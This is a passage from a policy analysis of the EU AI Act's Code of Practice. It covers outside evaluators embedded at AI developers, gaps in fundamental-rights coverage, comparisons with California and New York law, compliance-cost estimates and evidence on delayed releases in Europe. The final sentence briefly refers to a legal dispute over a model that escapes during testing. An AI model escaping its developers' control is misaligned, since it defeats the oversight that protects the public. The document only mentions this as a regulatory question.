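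Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The share of the evidence that the public sees can therefore change from one report to the next.

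OpenAI announced similar arrangements in mid-November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. At both companies, evaluators write their own conclusions while the developer controls some of the supporting evidence.

The critic SE Gyges rejected the idea as soon as Anthropic proposed it, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the terms, so the post does not assess METR's right to publish, but the point about revocation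 remains serious. Anthropic compares the evaluators to examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners answer to a public authority and a bank cannot send them away.

Oversight under the AI Act is closer to bank examination. The Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model and can fine a provider that refuses them access. But it must protect trade secrets, so it probably could not publish much of what Anthropic removed from METR's report. Binding oversight would let a public authority see the evidence, but the public would still have to rely on that authority's judgement. Anthropic seems to accept that governments have a role, since it aims to propose by 15 December how they could support embedded evaluators, including the evaluators' funding and independence.

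### Critics who want stronger rules

Some critics think the EU's rules already leave out too much. Seven members of the European Parliament, for example, objected that the third draft of the Code made it voluntary to deal with some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. According to Agence Europe, all seven had worked on the Act as rapporteurs, who lead Parliament's work on a law, or as shadow rapporteurs, who follow it for other political groups.

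The final Code addresses them only in part, because a signatory can still conclude that no risk to fundamental rights is systemic. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) call this a "fundamental rights gap" in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They find almost no reference to such rights in the four risks that every signatory must assess, apart from a limited overlap with harmful manipulation. They argue that large-scale discrimination and the systematic production of false information could threaten society as seriously as the listed risks. They note that the Digital Services Act, by contrast, explicitly requires very large platforms to assess effects on fundamental rights.

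Their own reading of the AI Act, however, explains much of the gap. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings of "specific":

- The whole category of risk must be new to the most advanced models. This would exclude nearly everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
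- The most advanced models must make the risk significantly greater.
- The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share them.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the third meaning of systemic risk because it could include discrimination and false information, but they conclude that the second fits the Act better. Under the second meaning, biased output is a systemic risk only if the most advanced models make the problem significantly worse. If the drafters had required every signatory to treat discrimination as a systemic risk, they would have opened themselves to accusations of overreach from the other side. Hacker and colleagues therefore want legislators to change the definition so that the Act no longer implies that only the most advanced models can cause systemic harm.

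Soder and Prović (2025) point out in *From Code to Compliance* that the EU's whistleblower directive probably does not protect employees who want to report dangers if they work in the United States, where most of the leading developers employ their researchers.

### What California and New York chose

American state laws are a useful comparison because state legislators were not bound by the AI Act's wording. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, amended to resemble SB 53, will apply from January 2027. Both laws place their main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold.

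| Subject | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | In the Code | Required and public | Required and public |
| Report on each new model | In the Code, for the AI Office | Required and public | Required and public |
| Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days in the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Default in the Code | Disclose any use of it | Disclose any use of it |
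| Internal use of models | Unclear | Framework must cover it | Framework must cover it |
| Copyright policy | Required | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

California also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data under a separate law.

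The overlap weakens the claim that the Code's main safety measures are excessive or unique to Europe. Two American legislatures not bound by EU law also chose written frameworks, model reports and fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. Soder and Prović found the same agreement in international commitments and in British and American guidance, and concluded that the Code mainly adds detail and legal weight. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) predicted that the Code would give other lawmakers a "playbook". The American laws do not prove that it did, because several developers had already written their own frameworks of this kind.

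American legislators were more cautious about outside evaluation, which is also the safety measure that European industry has attacked most. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required annual outside audits, and the state's 2025 law only requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. The comparison also supports Ebers because California and New York put the duty to have a safety framework in statutes that elected legislators voted on, and the EU could have done the same.

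### A need for oversight is not a legal basis

Someone could accept all five premises and still object to the Code, because EU institutions have only the powers that the treaties and legislation give them, however good the reason for a rule. The General Court applied this principle in the dispute over supervisory fees, where it annulled the decisions even though it agreed that a common method was useful. Similarly, a regulator may urgently need to know that someone has stolen a model's weights, but that need does not make the theft a "serious incident" under the Act.

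The argument from need also supports some rules better than others. It strongly supports the model reports, because they give a public authority information that only the developer has. It gives little support to the Code's treatment of acceptable risk, which lets each provider set its own criteria. If competition penalises careful companies, the obvious remedy is a limit that applies to everyone. Under the Code, a cautious company that delays a model can still lose customers to a signatory with looser criteria.

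The premise about broken promises has a similar weakness. Signatories can leave the Code whenever they like, so only the Act and the Commission's powers make the commitment last. This is a strong argument for Article 55 and the power to fine, but it does not show that Article 55 needed 40 pages of explanation. Defenders have to justify that length by the need for clarity.

Oversight also achieves little if the regulator cannot interpret what it receives. Soder and Prović put the AI Office's capacity and technical expertise first among the obstacles to making the Code work. Much of the redacted evidence in METR's November assessment had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain, although they had far better access than the AI Office normally would. Hacker and colleagues cite scholars who warn of "risk theatre", in which companies and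 regulators appear to control a danger that nobody has properly defined.

Defenders can answer that regulators will not learn to judge these risks unless companies have to document them. Soder and Prović expect the reports and incident records to provide the first detailed evidence of how frontier developers manage risk, which could show whether the developers' assessments predict real problems. This is a good reason to require records and reports even before anyone knows how to set a limit on risk. It is a weaker reason to regulate how a company organises itself or whom it admits, because those measures need evidence that they reduce risk as well as a basis in the Act.

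## What compliance costs and whether the rules have held back releases

Meta predicted in July 2025 that the Code would "throttle" frontier models in Europe, and trade groups have called its measures disproportionate and burdensome. These claims about consequences are testable, but much of the evidence people cite concerns other parts of the AI Act or other laws.

### What a model provider pays

The most useful estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, was not neutral. It published the memo as negotiators were finishing the Act, and used the results to recommend stricter duties than they were considering.

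The memo costs Article 28b of Parliament's June 2023 position, the most demanding text then under discussion. It counts only work that companies were not already doing, in three parts:

- internal evaluation, by five extra full-time staff for three months on San Francisco salaries, with a third more time for each tenfold increase in training compute;
- external evaluation, at between €101,162 and €410,201 per model, based on talks with experts and on prices in other regulated industries;
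- documentation and quality management, at a flat €360,000, a figure derived from the Commission's estimates for high-risk systems.

The Future Society compares the total with the investment needed to build the model, which includes chips, other hardware, energy and a year of staff costs.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Investment in the model | Added compliance cost | Share of investment | Compared with staff and energy costs alone |
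|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% | 2.0% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% | 2.4% |
| 10^26 | €1.99 billion | €1.41 million | 0.07% | 2.8% |

The last column leaves out hardware because a company can use the same chips for many models, so counting their full price would make compliance look cheaper than it is. Even without hardware, compliance adds less than 3% to the cost.

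The memo estimated the costs of an earlier version of the Act. Under the final Act, the provider of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally has no evaluation duties, and Chapter V does not require a quality management system. By the memo's figures, technical documentation would cost that provider only €20,000 to €30,000. The provider must also prepare a copyright policy and a training summary, for which the memo gives no separate estimates.

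For frontier models, the estimate is probably too low. The Future Society called it an upper bound, but the Code has since added security goals, incident deadlines, regular updates to model reports and free access for outside evaluators. Five people working for a few months seems a small team for this much work. Still, ten times the estimate for a 10^26 model would be about €14 million, or 0.7% of the investment.

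Delay could cost much more than staff. A company that expects a product to earn €1 billion a year in Europe would postpone about €83 million in revenue if it had to hold the product back for a month, about as long as the Code suggests giving outside evaluators. That is nearly 60 times the highest compliance cost in the table. The real figure may be zero, because a company can often run the tests alongside its other preparations. But Google's worry about steps that slow approvals deserves more attention than complaints about paperwork.

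Participants in the debate also cite much larger percentages, mostly from work on high-risk AI systems. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the Commission's estimate that the Act would add 6–10% to investments in developing such systems. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats higher estimates from other works, which put the cost of complying with the Act in general at up to €400,000 or 17% of development costs.

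These percentages do not apply to frontier models. Documentation and testing costs grow much more slowly than training costs, so a sum that strains the budget for a small recruitment tool can be trivial for a large model. The €400,000 would be less than 0.1% of the investment in GPT-4.

### How much of the work is new

In 2025, Lily Stelling and co-authors compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what companies already did. They looked for passages relevant to each measure in the public documents of more than a dozen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most measures, they found such passages from at least five companies.

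This suggests that the drafters took much of the safety chapter from existing practice. But a relevant passage does not establish compliance, which Stelling and her co-authors did not set out to judge. A company can describe its testing without meeting the draft's conditions, and may not do everything it describes. Even if five of a dozen or more companies had passages relevant to a measure, it could still have been new to many of the others. The method reveals least about developers that publish little, which probably have the most work to do to comply.

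Since then, the amount of new work for the leading companies has probably shrunk. The drafters removed outside risk assessment from the final Code. A large American developer that left the EU would still have to write much of the same material, because California's SB 53 requires it to publish its safety protocols, according to eTrade for all. OpenAI and Anthropic have also voluntarily let in outside evaluators.

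The remaining new tasks are mostly specific to Europe: sending unpublished safety reports to the AI Office, filling in its documentation form, having a copyright policy and using outside evaluators by default.

### Products that reached Europe late

TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, from April 2025, lists several products that were released late in the EU or not at all. Three months earlier, Fortune (2025) had blamed Europe's legal landscape for similar delays, including the delay of OpenAI's video tool Sora. The table adds later cases.

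| Product | What happened in the EU | What is known about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sora (OpenAI) | Still unavailable in January 2025, after a launch in late 2024 | The Act's duties on models did not yet apply |
| Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | Arrived 18 months after the US launch | A dispute about training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence | Had only just arrived in April 2025 | Apple had blamed the Digital Markets Act |
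| Google's AI Overviews | Arrived nine months after the US launch, in eight countries by April 2025 | The Act's duties on models did not yet apply |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Withheld in April 2025 | The Act's duties on models did not yet apply |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | Retired by their owner | The owner cited the AI Act among its reasons |
| Muse agent (Meta) | Launched on 7 December 2026, 90 days after the US | The UK got it only two weeks before the EU |

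The first five delays in the table began before Chapter V applied, though TechRepublic blamed "EU AI rules" in its headline. Companies could still have held products back because they expected trouble later, but the Act's timetable gave them a reason to release models sooner. If Meta had released Llama 4 in Europe in April 2025, it would have had until August 2027 to comply.

Other laws explain some of these cases better. In June 2024, Apple attributed its delay to the Digital Markets Act, which requires dominant platforms to open their systems to rivals. The same month, Meta paused the European launch of its assistant after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to postpone training on users' public posts.

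The retirement of two Stable Diffusion image models is the clearest case in which a company named the AI Act as a reason. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) quotes the models' owner as saying that it retired them partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements", and it also wanted to clean up and consolidate its range. Both models date from 2022, so their retirement did not deprive Europe of frontier models.

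### Data protection caused more delays than the AI Act

A list of cases cannot show how common delays are, because releases that arrive on time are rarely reported. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* gives a fuller picture. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared availability in the US, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each gap.

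| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the time | 71 days, for one web app | None |

The 71-day delay was for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, before the Act entered into force. Only the web app was late, and developers in the EU could build on the model through its programming interface from the same day as Americans. This is relevant to Meta's warning about European companies that build on frontier models, because those companies mostly need the interface.

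GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release, evidently counting the EU and the UK separately. It tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other factors, such as computing shortages, language support or unfinished products. Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection, especially the use of personal data for training. Models that handle images, audio or video faced greater barriers than text models. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, blamed "primarily the GDPR" (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release.

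The study ends in May 2026, so it covers only ten months in which the model duties applied and none in which the Commission could fine anyone. According to Figueiredo (2026), the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later. The study also relies on public sources, and a company may prefer to blame regulators when its product is not ready, so the study may overstate the effect of regulation in general.

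Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found that no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 reached the EU late. If the rules were holding back frontier models, delays should have increased after August 2025. GovAI suggests that delays declined because companies have become more commercial and regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to these models.

American policy may now be a bigger obstacle to releases than EU law. OpenAI and Anthropic released some models only to selected organisations, and GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) describes a three-month wait that ended in September. Given the timing, the export controls may explain that wait better than EU law does.

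### The missing comparison

The UK is the closest available comparison for a Europe without the rules, because its data protection law resembles the EU's but it has no AI Act. Going by GovAI's percentages, delays affected about 15 more releases in the EU than in the UK. But that difference built up over eight years, mostly before Chapter V applied, and GovAI attributes it to the EU's stricter enforcement of data protection law and slower clarification of what that law requires.

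Britain is also an imperfect comparison. It is a smaller market with its own competition rules, and a company that plans one launch for all of Europe may delay its British release because of EU law. A better test would be whether the gap between British and EU releases has widened since enforcement began in August 2026, but there have been too few releases so far to tell.

Meta's Muse agent, an early case, launched in America on 8 September and in Britain two weeks before the EU (Faisal 2026, *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*). Britain has no AI Act, but its users still waited about 76 of the 90 days that EU users waited. The Act could account for the extra two weeks in the EU, but so could translation or arrangements with local partners.

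Launch dates also miss some possible effects. If Google postponed a launch worldwide to finish tests that the Code requires, a comparison of American and European dates would show no delay. The comparison would also leave out a model that a start-up decided not to train because of the rules, or a feature that a company removed everywhere. These effects could be large or negligible, and none of the studies measures them.

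Delaying a release can also prevent harm. A month spent fixing a dangerous flaw would count as a cost in GovAI's data, but the harm avoided would not appear. TechRepublic reports that BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, and the privacy group noyb want developers to make products that protect their customers' safety and privacy.

### Meta compared with the signatories

Meta's record is worse than that of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have all signed the Code. But the data go back to 2018, and Meta had already withheld models before the Code existed, so its refusal to sign cannot explain most of the difference. The figures also cannot show that signing speeds up a release, because companies that value the European market may be more willing both to sign and to launch there.

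Meta remains in the European market. *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch of Meta's agent, which runs on the company's Muse Spark model. By offering the agent in the EU, Meta places that model on the market, if it had not done so already, and takes on the duties in Article 53 without relying on the Code.

The launch therefore counts against a strong version of Meta's prediction. It is weaker evidence of the Code's effect, because Meta does not have to follow the Code. The signatories' releases are a better test of that effect. In the period GovAI studied, signatories had fewer delays than Meta in releasing public models in Europe, and by early 2026 they had none.

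### Evidence on uncertainty

General business surveys mostly reach companies that use AI or build it into products. If most of these companies found the AI Act confusing, that would be very weak evidence that the handful of developers subject to Article 55 do too. Industry also pays for many such surveys, and respondents who hope for lighter rules have a reason to report confusion.

Public documents provide more direct evidence, though mainly about smaller developers. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million description pages on Hugging Face about a month after fines became possible. Only 1,394 pages, or 0.033%, had a relevant mention of the Act. About four fifths of these claimed compliance or assigned responsibility for it, usually without explaining how the developer had complied.

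One developer claimed that its model was not general-purpose because it fell below a threshold of 10^23 operations "under the EU AI Act". That figure comes from the Commission's Guidelines, not from the Act. Critics say that readers treat guidance as law. This developer made that mistake, but used it to argue that it had no duties.

It is hard to tell why the other pages do not mention the Act. Some developers may not know about it, while others may rely on the open-source exemptions or leave legal matters to their lawyers. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that many who rely on those exemptions may not qualify, because earlier research found frequent gaps in documentation and licences.

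Developers without lawyers can turn to online compliance checkers, most of which ask about a product and list the rules that apply to it. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) assessed 12 of these tools and found them better at identifying a category than at explaining what it requires. Nine covered the classification of models with systemic risk in Article 51, seven covered the duties of all model providers in Article 53, and six covered the safety duties in Article 55.

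The researchers also ran six scenarios, including one about a provider of a general-purpose model, through eight questionnaire-based checkers. On average, 65% of the sentences in the checkers' reports contained a word that signals doubt or a condition, such as "may" or "if". The figure for the Commission's checker was 83%, the second-highest of the eight. Rates in collections of scientific and similar texts range from about 13% to 23%.

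Some of this caution is appropriate, because the answer often depends on facts that were not entered into the tool. Most of the scenarios also concerned AI systems, and a questionnaire's weaknesses do not necessarily reflect weaknesses in the law. Tao and colleagues studied help for small businesses and individual developers, whereas Meta and Google can ask specialist lawyers. Still, if most sentences in the supervisor's own tool are hedged, small companies have good reason to feel unsure.

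Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on Europe's economy called for fewer regulatory burdens, described the Act as "a source of uncertainty" in a speech on 16 September 2025, according to *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* (Kroet and Genovese, 2025). But he said that the codes and the Commission's guidelines "have clarified responsibilities", and he asked for a pause only for the next stage, the rules for high-risk systems. He also asked for deeper reform of the GDPR, according to *Five takeaways for tech from Draghi's speech* (Markeviciute, 2025).

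Draghi had no obvious motive to exaggerate the Code's merits, so his remarks are some evidence against Meta's claim that it created uncertainty. But he was judging as an outsider, six weeks after the duties began to apply and nearly a year before the Commission could enforce them. He also spoke before the dispute over whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, a question that the codes and guidelines he praised do not resolve.
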